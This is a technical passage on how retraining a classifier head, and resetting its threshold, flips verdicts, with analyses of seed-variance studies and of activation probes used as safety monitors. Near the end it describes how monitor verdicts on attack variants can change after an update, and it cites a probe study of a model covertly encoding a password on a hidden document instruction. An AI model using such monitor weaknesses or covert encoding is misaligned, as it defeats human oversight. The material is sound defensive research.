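An input's score varies from one retraining to the next, and its verdict changes when the score crosses the threshold. This happens often if the threshold is near the middle of the input's range of scores, and almost never if it is close to either end.

### The chance that two runs disagree

Take one input and retrain the head many times under the same conditions. Suppose the input's scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the threshold $\tau$ stays fixed. A run then flags the input with probability

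$$p=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two independent runs disagree if only one of them flags the input. As in the earlier example of an input flagged in 5% of runs, the chance of this is

$$2p(1-p)$$

| Distance of the mean score from the threshold | Runs that give the less common verdict | Chance that two runs disagree |
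|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1σ | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 0.27% |

How often a verdict flips depends only on the input's distance from the threshold in units of $\sigma$. The verdict on an input half a logit away flips 27% of the time if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and less than once in a million times if $\sigma$ is 0.1.

*Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula for a logistic regression head with random noise in its weights, added deliberately to hide whether any one person's record was in the training data. If every weight receives independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the score of an input $\phi$ has standard deviation $\sigma_w\lVert\phi\rVert$. The paper reports $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a trained model gives a particular verdict.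 This is twice the chance that two models disagree, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. One record in the experiments describes a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. At the strongest privacy setting, about 42% of the models classified the tumour as benign, so two models trained on the same data would disagree about this patient 49% of the time.

*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) defines a related measure, the classification instability index, as the share of models retrained on bootstrap samples whose verdict on a patient differs from the original model's. At a distance of 1σ from the threshold, the index is about 16% if the original model gave the more common verdict and 84% if it did not. The average of the two, weighted by how often each case occurs, is again 26.7%.

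A team that has trained only one head knows one score, $s_1$, and not the mean $\mu$. If scores are spread fairly evenly around the threshold, the next run's score is centred on $s_1$ with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$, and the chance of a flip is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|s_1-\tau|}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

For observed margins of 1σ, 2σ and 3σ, this gives 24%, 7.9% and 1.7%. The 3σ figure is about six times the one in the table, because an input that scored 3σ from the threshold in one run may have a mean score closer to the threshold.

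### From one input to a body of traffic

An input flips when the threshold lies between its two scores. Let $f(\tau)$ be the density of scores at the threshold, meaning the share of traffic per logit. Among inputs whose two scores are a distance $g$ apart, a share of about $g\,f(\tau)$ will have the threshold in the gap. Averaging over the gaps gives

$$\text{churn}\approx f(\tau)\,\mathbb{E}|s_1-s_2|=\frac{2\sigma f(\tau)}{\sqrt\pi}$$

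The second step uses the normal distribution. The difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 logits and each one-logit interval near the threshold contains 2% of traffic, so $f(\tau)=0.02$. Churn is then about 1.1%, or 11,300 flips per million inputs. The 2% of inputs with mean scores within 1σ of the threshold account for 73% of the flips, and the 4% within 2σ account for 97%.

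Halving either $\sigma$ or the density halves the churn. The formula does not include accuracy, but *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that disagreement and error rates can be nearly equal in well-calibrated networks.

A strict detector has few scores near its threshold and therefore little churn, but much of what it flags can still change. Suppose it flags 0.1% of traffic and the score density falls by a factor of $e$ with each logit, which makes $f(\tau)$ about 0.001. With $\sigma$ still 0.5, churn is about 0.056%, or 560 flips per million inputs. But the detector flags only 1,000 inputs per million. After retraining, it stops flagging about 280 of those and flags about 280 others, so more than a quarter of the cases sent to reviewers are new.

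### When the threshold moves too

So far we have treated the threshold as fixed, but teams usually reset it after training. A common method is to choose a target false positive rate, score a set of harmless examples and place the threshold so that the target share of them scores above it. This threshold is a quantile estimated from a finite sample, so it has its own error, which *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (2021) takes into account.

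For a false positive rate of 0.1% on 10,000 harmless examples, the threshold sits at about the tenth-highest score. Another 10,000 examples from the same traffic might have six or fifteen scores above that threshold. If the threshold rests on $k$ examples, the actual false positive rate has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt k$, which is 32% for $k=10$. In 95% of samples, the actual rate will be between 0.05% and 0.17%. This error depends only on the ranks of the scores, so a better final layer doesn't reduce it. With the same 10,000 examples, the relative error is 10% for a target of 1%, and 100% for a target of 0.01%, where a single example sets the threshold.

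Published detectors' thresholds often rest on about ten examples. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, sets a 5% threshold on 200 prompts, which leaves ten above it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set part of their probes' thresholds at 1% on 1,000 harmless prompts, which also leaves ten. They repeated this on 1,000 random splits of the data and also tried a 5% target, which rests on 50 examples. Under the $1/\sqrt k$ rule, the spread at 5% should be 0.45 times the spread at 1%, and they measured 0.36 to 0.45 times.

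Larger samples reduce the error. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a detector of manipulated images with a 5% threshold based on 5,000 images flagged 5.58% of 5,000 new harmless ones, which is within the range of chance. But a larger sample only helps if it resembles the traffic. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the monitors' thresholds flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from one collection of chat logs, with a sampling error of about a tenth of that target. The same thresholds flag 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from another collection. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds based on a curated set of prompts produced flag rates above the target on real users' traffic in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Sampling error alone would have put about half of those rates below the target.

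We convert the error in the false positive rate into logits by dividing it by the density of harmless scores at the threshold. If we assume that nearly all traffic is harmless, the threshold of the strict detector above has a standard deviation of about 0.32 logits. Variances add, so the distance between an input's score and the threshold now has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.32^2}$, or 0.59 logits. This raises expected churn from about 560 to about 670 flips per million inputs.

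This sum treats the errors in the scores and the threshold as independent, which is sometimes too pessimistic. If retraining adds 0.3 to every score, including those of the harmless examples used to set the threshold, the threshold also rises by 0.3 and no verdict changes. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) applies this idea to the whole range of a security classifier's scores. After each retraining, it fits a new map from raw scores to false positive rates, so that a customer's threshold corresponds to the same false positive rate in every release. Because the map preserves the order of the new head's scores, it can't undo flips caused by the new head ranking inputs differently.

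The direction of the flips helps distinguish a moved threshold from noisy scores. If the threshold falls by 0.3 logits and no score changes, every flip goes from "pass" to "flag". Independent noise in the scores causes about equally many flips in each direction. The table continues the example with $\sigma=0.5$ and $f(\tau)=0.02$, with counts in inputs per million.

| What changes | Newly flagged | Newly released |
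|---|---|---|
| Threshold falls by 0.3 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Scores vary between runs | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Both | 9,100 | 3,100 |

When both happen, the total is 12,200. This is far less than the sum of the separate effects because the noise moves some scores back across the lowered threshold. The difference between the two columns is still 6,000, which is the density times the size of the move. A team can therefore estimate how far the threshold moved relative to the scores by dividing the change in the number of flagged inputs by the density.

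### Three meanings of "borderline"

People may call an input borderline because experts disagree about its label, because its score lies near the threshold, or because its score varies widely from run to run. These conditions often occur together, but any one of them can occur without the others. The threshold is 0 in the following invented cases.

| Input | Do experts agree? | Mean score | σ | Chance of a flip |
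|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks for a program that secretly records a child's keystrokes | No | 4.0 | 0.2 | practically 0 |
| An administrator asks which versions of Apache Struts need a security patch | Yes, harmless | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.006% |
| Someone asks for attack code in a language that is rare in the training data | Yes, harmful | 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% |

In the keystroke case, the developers have settled the dispute with a policy, and the training set contains hundreds of similar requests, all labelled harmful. The head learns the policy and applies it in every run. If the labels were evenly split, the head would tend towards a score near 0 for such requests, which is a probability near 0.5 and close to the threshold. With a large group of examples, that score could still be very stable across runs, because examples near a probability of 0.5 constrain the weights more than confident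 ones do.

The patch question lies close to the threshold, but is four standard deviations away from it. The request for attack code lies much further from the threshold, yet its verdict flips about one time in eight.

A single head's confidence reflects the margin but not the spread, $\sigma$. A score of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 whether $\sigma$ is 0.2 or 2.0. An unusual input can get a high score because it lines up well with a linear head's weights, yet also have a large component in a poorly covered direction. The variance formula for linear heads can detect this, but it requires the training data as well as the score. Confidence also depends on the scale of the weights. If training continues until every weight has doubled, both the margin and $\sigma$ double. With a threshold of 0, all probabilities then move closer to 0 or 1, but exactly as many verdicts flip as before.

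Riley and Collins give an extreme example, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on 752 patients with default software settings. For patients whose estimated risk was 0.6 or more in the original model, the bootstrap models' estimates ranged from about 0 to 1. Limiting the depth of the trees removed much of this instability. They think cases near the threshold are always the most likely to change classification, but that with small samples the index can also be high far from the threshold.

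The share of flips that a model's confidence fails to identify varies by dataset. For Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry classifiers, the 10% of test molecules with the highest predictive entropy, a measure of one model's uncertainty, contained 21–47% of the flips. Ranking the molecules by disagreement between retrained models instead raised the range to 25–60%. The gain was 1 to 13 percentage points, so confidence was a useful guide to flips and sometimes almost as good as retraining.

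A stable verdict can still be wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, finds that disagreement between equally good models is concentrated in particular samples, mostly ones the models often get wrong. It also finds samples on which nearly all the models give the same wrong answer. If the attack request above scored −3.0 with a $\sigma$ of 0.2, every retrained head would let it through.

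### Where the normal model fails

The normal model assumes a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of scores. A nonlinear head with several optima may not produce one. Suppose an input scores 4 in 70% of runs and −1 in the other 30%. Two runs disagree 42% of the time, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation predicts 24%. The normal model can also overestimate disagreement. If an input scores 1 in 95% of runs and −3 in the rest, two runs disagree 9.5% of the time, but the model predicts 29%.

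In both cases, only the calculation of $p$ from $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fails. The expression $2p(1-p)$ holds for any distribution of scores, and a team can estimate $p$ directly as the share of runs that flag the input. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses this approach in a measure called self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different bootstrap samples agree. The first form of the churn formula, $f(\tau)\,\mathbb{E}|s_1-s_2|$, does not require normal scores either.

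The churn formula does assume that the density stays roughly constant across the range over which scores move. With $f(\tau)=0.02$, a $\sigma$ of 50 logits would imply churn of 113%, which is impossible. Also, $\sigma$ doesn't always fall with the inverse square root of the number of examples, as it does for a well-behaved linear head. When Prastalo and Jablonka enlarged one training set from 200 molecules to 968, that rule and the churn formula together implied a drop in churn from 18.2% to about 8%, but churn fell only to 16.1%. Their networks were nonlinear, and with churn that high, the assumption of a roughly constant density is also doubtful.

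Errors shared between inputs are another problem for calculations like these, which can be very accurate when the noise is independent. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorts training problems by how often a language model solves them in 32 attempts. Each attempt is a separate random draw, and a binomial model of the threshold decision predicts the agreement between two such sortings to within 0.004. A retrained head, by contrast, applies the same weights to every input, and an error in its constant term $b$ moves all scores by the same amount.

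Shared errors do not change the expected churn, but they make the number of flips in any single update much less predictable. If the errors were independent, the 11,300 flips per million inputs in the earlier example would vary by only about 100 between pairs of runs. If every score moved by the same random amount, the average would still be 11,300, but the standard deviation would be about 8,500, and all the flips in a given update would go in the same direction. Near-copies of an input also flip together. If an attacker sends one prompt a thousand times with small changes, the detector may catch nearly all the copies before an update and almost none afterwards.

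Shire and Kim show how much error rates can change when scores move together. They kept each probe and its threshold fixed and replaced the underlying language model. The false positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B v0.1 replaced the base model, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Another Mistral update reduced the share of attacks the probe detected from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with little change in AUROC. They then tested whether the harmless scores had shifted and stretched as a group. In their second set of updates, a shift and stretch together explained the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, but in only 17 of the 22 where the rate had changed appreciably. A shift alone did so in 46 of the 63. A new language model probably moves scores much more than a retrained head does on unchanged features, so these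 figures illustrate the mechanism but should not be used to estimate the size of its effect for retrained heads.

$\sigma$ differs between inputs, so the churn formula needs its average among inputs near the threshold, not among all inputs. Suppose most traffic has a $\sigma$ of 0.2, but the unusual texts that score near the threshold have a $\sigma$ of 1.0. With a density of 0.02, the formula gives churn of 0.45% if we use 0.2 and 2.3% if we correctly use 1.0. In the experiments of Kulynych and colleagues, even some points relatively far from the decision boundary had high disagreement. Verdicts on rare classes may be especially likely to flip. On the three most imbalanced datasets of Prastalo and Jablonka, verdicts on the rarer class flipped two to four times as often as those on the common one, though the counts don't show whether this was because the rarer class had a larger $\sigma$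 or because its scores were closer to the threshold. For a safety detector, the rarer class is usually the attacks, which would have little effect on an average $\sigma$ over all traffic.

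## Experiments that repeat training many times

Researchers can measure how much a classifier depends on chance by retraining it on the same data with the same recipe but a different random seed. The largest experiments of this kind, all from before 2025, trained the whole network, so the features varied between runs along with the final layer. Two studies from 2026 froze the features instead.

### Initial weights and data order

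In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues added a classification head of 2,048 weights with random starting values to BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights. They then trained the head and the rest of the model together. One seed set the head's initial weights and another set the order of the training examples. They tried every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on three small tasks and 15 seeds of each kind on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in all.

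The table gives the standard deviation of validation performance, in points on each task's metric. In the last two columns, one seed is fixed and the other varies.

| Task | Training examples | All runs | Same initial weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
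| Is a film review positive? | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Fixing either seed barely reduces the spread. If the two seeds' effects simply added up, fixing one would remove its share of the variance. Squaring the figures for the three small tasks shows that initial weights alone account for roughly 9% to 21% of the variance and data order alone for 6% to 12%. The rest depends on the combination of weights and data order, or on randomness that neither seed controlled.

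Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others. On every task, the best and worst seeds of each kind differed significantly (p < 0.05), and one set of initial weights ranked among the top three on all four tasks. However, they chose the best and worst seeds after seeing the results, from 300 possible pairs when there were 25 seeds and 105 when there were 15. If we apply a standard correction and multiply each p-value by the number of pairs, only two of the eight comparisons stay below 0.05.

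### Runs that learned nothing

Much of the spread on the small tasks came from failed runs, which did no better than always giving the most common answer. Later that year, two studies traced most of these failures to the optimiser.

Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square start at zero, so they are too small early in training, and the original algorithm corrects for this. The version that most people used for BERT left the correction out. With the standard settings, the omission makes the tenth step about 6.5 times too large, the hundredth 3.2 times and the thousandth 1.3 times. Training on a small dataset typically took fewer than a thousand steps, so it ended while the steps were still too large.

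Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT-large with 50 seeds on each of four small datasets, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the runs on the sentence-inference task (the second in the table) scored below 55%, close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the spread. In 20 further runs with it, test accuracy on that task had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Dodge and colleagues had measured 6.9, though on a different split of the data.

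Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, found that in failed runs the gradients in the lower layers shrank almost to zero. The training loss stayed near 0.69, which is the loss of a model that gives every answer a probability of one half. They also tested the common explanation that small datasets cause the failures, and found that too few training steps caused the instability more than too few examples did. When they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained for the usual three passes, many more runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have needed, the spread in results between runs returned almost to its original level and only one run failed.

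The successful runs had nearly equal training losses but still differed noticeably in accuracy on new examples. For safety classifiers, this variation matters more than the failed runs, because a head on frozen features has no lower layers in which gradients could vanish. A nonlinear head can still reach different solutions that fit the training data equally well.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the crossed design with the corrected optimiser, using ten seeds for the initial weights and ten for data order and dropout together. The two sources again contributed about equally to the variation in results. The team also replaced up to six of BERT's top pretrained blocks with random weights before training. Although this made the starting weights far more random, the standard deviation on the sentence-inference task fell from 2.5 points to 1.6. The amount of randomness at the start is therefore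 a poor predictor of how much the results will vary.

### Lucky seeds on new data

Dodge and colleagues improved on published results by keeping the best of hundreds of runs. On the sentence-inference task, the best run reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier work. But they scored that run on the same 277 validation examples they used to choose it, so the gain could have been partly luck.

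*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) tested this on a much larger scale with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Jordan trained a nine-layer image network for 4, 16 or 64 passes through the data, 60,000 times for each length, and also evaluated 60,000 untrained networks. Training changed the whole network rather than only the final layer. After 64 passes, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

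Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and found that a seed's advantage on one half barely carried over to the other. Runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run was no better than average.

The explanation is that the errors on different images were almost independent of each other. Take two of the test images. The networks classified one correctly in 36.2% of runs and the other in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, a network would get both right in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. More generally, if image $i$ is wrong in a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs and the errors are independent, the test error on $n$ images has variance

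$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the 64-pass networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The small excess gives an estimate of how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of new images from the same source, which Jordan calls the distribution-wise variation. Its standard deviation was only 0.033 points.

Two runs can be almost equally accurate even if they often classify particular inputs differently. Each of the two example images is classified correctly by one run and incorrectly by the other in nearly half of all pairs of runs, but these differences cancel out across thousands of images.

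Errors are nearly independent only when the networks train for long enough. After four passes, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the actual figure was 0.56. Most of that was distribution-wise (0.52 points), so some of these networks really were better than others. A head whose training is stopped early may behave the same way. Errors may not be nearly independent for fully trained linear heads either, because changing one weight changes the score of every input that has the corresponding feature.

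Two recipes with the same average accuracy can also differ in stability. Jordan reduced average accuracy to 87.5% either by removing 80% of the training data or by switching off data augmentation (random flips, shifts and masking of the training images). Training without augmentation produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs as training on less data.

Jordan's experiments also help explain why fixing one seed does so little. Earlier studies differ on whether initial weights or data order matters more. Jordan repeated the single-bit experiment of Summers and Dinneen and concluded that training is extremely sensitive to its starting conditions, so almost any difference between two runs can produce most of the variation, though this depends on how long training lasts. If so, when one source of randomness is removed, the others still produce nearly the same variation.

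### BERT-base and BERT-large

To see whether rerunning BERT is worthwhile, Jordan trained two sizes of it 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task, again without freezing the features.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Distribution-wise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80% | 0.21% |
| BERT-large | 2.24% | 2.08% |

For BERT-base, the 15% of seeds that did best on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set, so choosing the best of many runs would mostly fit the validation set. For BERT-large, the differences between runs were real, so it helps to follow the advice from Dodge and colleagues to train several times and keep the best run. Jordan describes BERT-large training as pathologically unstable, with test accuracy varying by more than 15 points, and failed runs like those Mosbach and colleagues studied probably account for part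 of this. Even with the corrected optimiser, Zhang and colleagues found that expected test performance fell when they chose from too many runs, and they recommend training five or ten.

The other exception was distribution shift, meaning that the test inputs come from a different source than the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard validation images and 0.071 points on a newer set that other researchers collected to match them. On a set of sketches of the same objects, it was 0.257 points, enough that 50 runs would typically include two that differ by more than a point. Two other shifted test sets also had far more variance than the matched ones, and Jordan does not know why variance is higher under distribution shift.

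Repeated training runs may therefore produce safety classifiers that are equally accurate on familiar text but differ in quality on unfamiliar text. For linear heads, one possible reason is that the training data covers some directions in feature space poorly.

### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image networks, again with nothing frozen. The share of test images on which two networks disagreed was close to the share that a single network got wrong. A developer could then estimate the error rate from unlabelled data by training twice and counting disagreements.

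They prove that the two rates are equal, on average over runs, if the runs are calibrated as a group. For a detector, calibration means that if we collect all the inputs that a share $q$ of possible runs would flag, a share $q$ of those inputs is harmful, for every value of $q$. As before, two runs disagree on such an input with probability $2q(1-q)$.

We can find the error rate by splitting the group by true label. A share $q$ of the inputs is harmful, and a run misses each of these with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ is harmless, and a run flags each of these with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. The two rates are equal in every group, so they are equal across all inputs. They can differ on a single input, since every run could get it wrong and no two runs would disagree.

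The table shows how close the rates came for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaged over 100 models.

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap can be no larger than a particular measure of calibration error. In these experiments the bound was loose, at about 10 points when the actual gap was 3. On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the relation often held when the training and test images were in different styles, but it failed for some combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. Without labels, a developer cannot check whether the condition holds, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain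 when to expect it.

For many safety heads, the disagreement rate between training runs does not match the error rate. A linear head with an L2 penalty, trained to convergence on fixed data, makes the same decisions for every seed, so disagreement is zero even though the head still makes errors. A strict threshold also breaks calibration. If a detector's probabilities are accurate and stable and it flags inputs above 0.9, inputs at 0.8 pass in every run although four in five of them are harmful. Disagreement on those inputs is zero and the error rate is 80%. Low disagreement between two retrained heads is therefore no evidence that either is accurate.

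Where calibration does hold, Jordan shows that it predicts how much test accuracy will vary. In a task with two classes, expected disagreement is the average of $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, so with independent errors the variance above equals the disagreement rate divided by $2n$. Replacing disagreement with the error rate gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error})\approx\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

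Jordan tested this on 511 two-class tasks, covering every way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and the predictions fitted almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$). For a classifier with a 5% error rate on 10,000 inputs, the formula gives a standard deviation across runs of 0.16 percentage points in the error rate, or 16 inputs, even though two runs would disagree on about 500 inputs.

### Freezing the features

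A linear model trained on fixed inputs is the simplest frozen-feature case because it has no layers beneath it to change. Jordan trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10 many times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was below 0.01 percentage points, or less than one image in 10,000. This fits the theory that a regularised linear head has a single optimum.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear heads can vary far more than this in practice. Its task is to recognise airports, power plants, data centres and other infrastructure in satellite images. The team trained linear heads on the frozen features of seven pretrained models, a method called linear probing, and also trained six of the models in full. They ran each version with three seeds, which changed the initial weights and the data order.

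The reported macro F1 score combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Its standard deviation across seeds covered almost the same range with frozen features (0.001 to 0.023) as with full training (0.002 to 0.029).

Guthrie and colleagues attribute the variation to unequal class sizes and the head's random starting weights. Their training setup probably let those starting weights affect the final head. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. In the usual implementation of AdamW, these settings remove only 0.2% of a starting weight that the data does not constrain over the roughly 20,000 training steps. They also used small batches at a constant learning rate and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, so two seeds could stop at different points. Freezing the features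 therefore does not guarantee that a linear head reaches its unique optimum.

Three seeds are too few to tell whether frozen heads are more stable than fully trained models. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from three runs has a 95% confidence interval from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The most stable head used only 64 features, which would fit the idea that using fewer features reduces variation, but one model is too little evidence to confirm this. The benchmark reports only aggregate scores, so the number of images whose classification changed is unknown.

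In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) isolated the head more cleanly. They computed features once with a frozen network, then trained several linear heads on those features with the same data and settings, changing only the initial weights. Their datasets included handwritten digits, chest X-rays and film reviews.

The researchers moved an input's features step by step in the direction that most favoured the next most likely class, rather than counting flips. The search succeeded if the predicted class changed within a fixed distance and number of steps. The share of successful searches varied substantially between heads, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Changing the strength of the weight decay shifted the average distance from the inputs to the decision boundary. When that distance was larger, fewer searches succeeded, again at nearly the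 same accuracy.

These results show that retraining only the head can change how close inputs are to the decision boundary. They do not measure how many verdicts change, since two heads can give the same verdict on every test input and still place the boundary at different distances from those inputs. The search also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight does not move a linear boundary through the origin, but it changes the size of the search steps, so some of the variation in success may not come from the boundary.

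### Rare attacks and changing inputs

The most important flips could be harder to see in safety data than in these benchmarks, because attacks on a deployed service may make up one input in a thousand or fewer. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in every class, and even the satellite benchmark has at least 70 test images in each class it reports.

In the earlier example, one input in a thousand is an attack and two versions disagree on 30% of the attacks. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, if errors are independent, the number of attacks caught would have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which changes overall accuracy by only 0.012 percentage points. In Jordan's experiment, accuracy varied by more than ten times as much for other reasons. A study that measures accuracy could therefore repeat training thousands of times without revealing that verdicts on attacks were unstable. Macro F1 is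 more sensitive to rare classes, but flips in opposite directions can still cancel out.

The classifiers in these experiments also assigned each input to its most likely class. A safety detector often uses a much stricter threshold, which depends on the few harmless examples with the highest scores. None of these studies retrained a head and then reset such a threshold, so their figures exclude flips caused by resetting it.

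The evidence on changing inputs is even weaker for frozen features. Jordan found a large spread on sketches, but in networks whose features changed between runs. Guthrie and colleagues tested a mild shift, with test images from different 200-kilometre squares than the training images, and left stronger shifts, such as unseen continents, to future work. Users who want to get past a safety classifier also change their inputs deliberately. They will tend to find the unusual wording that the training data cover worst, where theory predicts that retrained heads differ most.

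## Experiments with activation probes used as safety monitors

The language model beneath a probe stays fixed, so a team can compute the features once, save them to disk and train any number of heads on them, as Kramár and colleagues recommend for probes that read a single layer. This makes probes the closest match to the situation the theory describes. Google already runs them in its Gemini services.

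### One hundred seeds for each Gemini probe

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design on about 3,200 prompts with 100 random seeds. Data order did not affect training, so the seeds changed only the initial weights. They then used the validation data to set a separate threshold for each trained probe. The differences between seeds therefore include the effect of resetting the threshold, which the repeated-training experiments on image and language models left out.

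The test loss is a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets, and false alarms on ordinary traffic get the most weight. Some test prompts are about 900,000 tokens long, although these probes were trained only on short prompts.

The designs differ mainly in how they turn many token scores into one. The mean linear probe averages them. The EMA (exponential moving average) probe uses the same trained weights but takes the highest value that a running average of the scores reaches. Attention probes learn which tokens to weight more, and rolling attention probes do this within windows of ten tokens. MultiMax probes use several parallel sets of weights and add up the highest token score from each set. Two more designs come from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results.

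For each design, the table gives the test loss of the seed with the median validation loss, the seed with the lowest validation loss, and the seed that performed best on the test data.

| Probe design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation | Best seed on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, 10 sets, highest window | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Rolling attention, 10 sets, highest token | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
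| Rolling attention, 20 sets, highest window | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Rolling attention, 20 sets, highest token | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| AlphaEvolve, final version | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| AlphaEvolve, early version | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Linear, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, EMA | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

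Choosing the seed on validation data lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, but the median reduction across designs was 0.003. Most of the average reduction came from two designs, the 20-set rolling attention probe that takes the highest token (0.031) and MultiMax (0.023). The other eight designs improved by about 0.003 on average, though the EMA probe got slightly worse.

The choice of probe design mattered more than the choice of seed. Kramár and colleagues report a median-seed loss of 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for the mean linear probe, a gap of 0.039. (The lowest median-seed loss in their table is 0.027, which would make the gap 0.037.) They advise developers to compare designs before spending much effort on seeds. But how much the seed matters also depends on the design. For the 20-set rolling attention probe with the highest token, the median and best seeds differ in loss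 by 0.054, which is more than the gap between the two designs above.

Much of the variation arises after training, when the probe combines its token scores. With the same linear weights, the gap between the median and best seeds is 0.003 if the probe averages the token scores and 0.037 if it takes the highest running average. For the 20-set rolling attention probe, the gap is about 0.005 if it takes the highest window score and 0.054 if it takes the highest token score.

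A likely reason is that small differences between seeds on individual tokens mostly cancel out when averaged over a long prompt. A maximum depends on a few extreme tokens, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has many chances to contain one. The false alarm rates fit this explanation. The chosen mean linear probe flagged 0.5% of long harmless prompts, while the chosen EMA probe flagged 13.55%. The validation data contained only short prompts, so it was a poor guide to which seeds would perform well on long ones.

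These results agree with Jordan's finding that a lucky seed's advantage hardly carries over to new data unless the runs differ in quality. For the two Gemini designs with the largest gains, choosing the seed on validation data closed about half of the gap between the median seed and the best one. For the other eight designs, it closed about a fifth. The best seed on the test data was probably also lucky on that data, so the available improvement is smaller than it appears in the table. Each entry comes from a single seed, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 mean little.

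Kramár and colleagues also estimated what would happen if they repeated the whole procedure with 100 new seeds. They resampled their existing seeds many times, chose the best on validation data each time, and compared the test losses. The rolling attention probe they selected for further work beat the final AlphaEvolve probe in 51% of these comparisons, so a second sweep could easily reverse their order. The rolling attention probe beat both linear probes every time. For the error bars, they smoothed the distribution of losses because ordinary resampling kept choosing the same seed, and they excluded seeds whose training had failed. Seed choice typically caused more uncertainty than limited test data did for a prompted language model.

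### Logistic probes that hardly change

*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan et al., 2026) found much less variation with a simpler head. Its probes detect when a language model is covertly encoding data, such as when an instruction hidden in a document tells it to disguise a password as an acrostic. Each probe is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The team trained on eight kinds of encoding and tested on a ninth, repeating this so that each kind was tested once. For five of their eight language models, they did this with three seeds.

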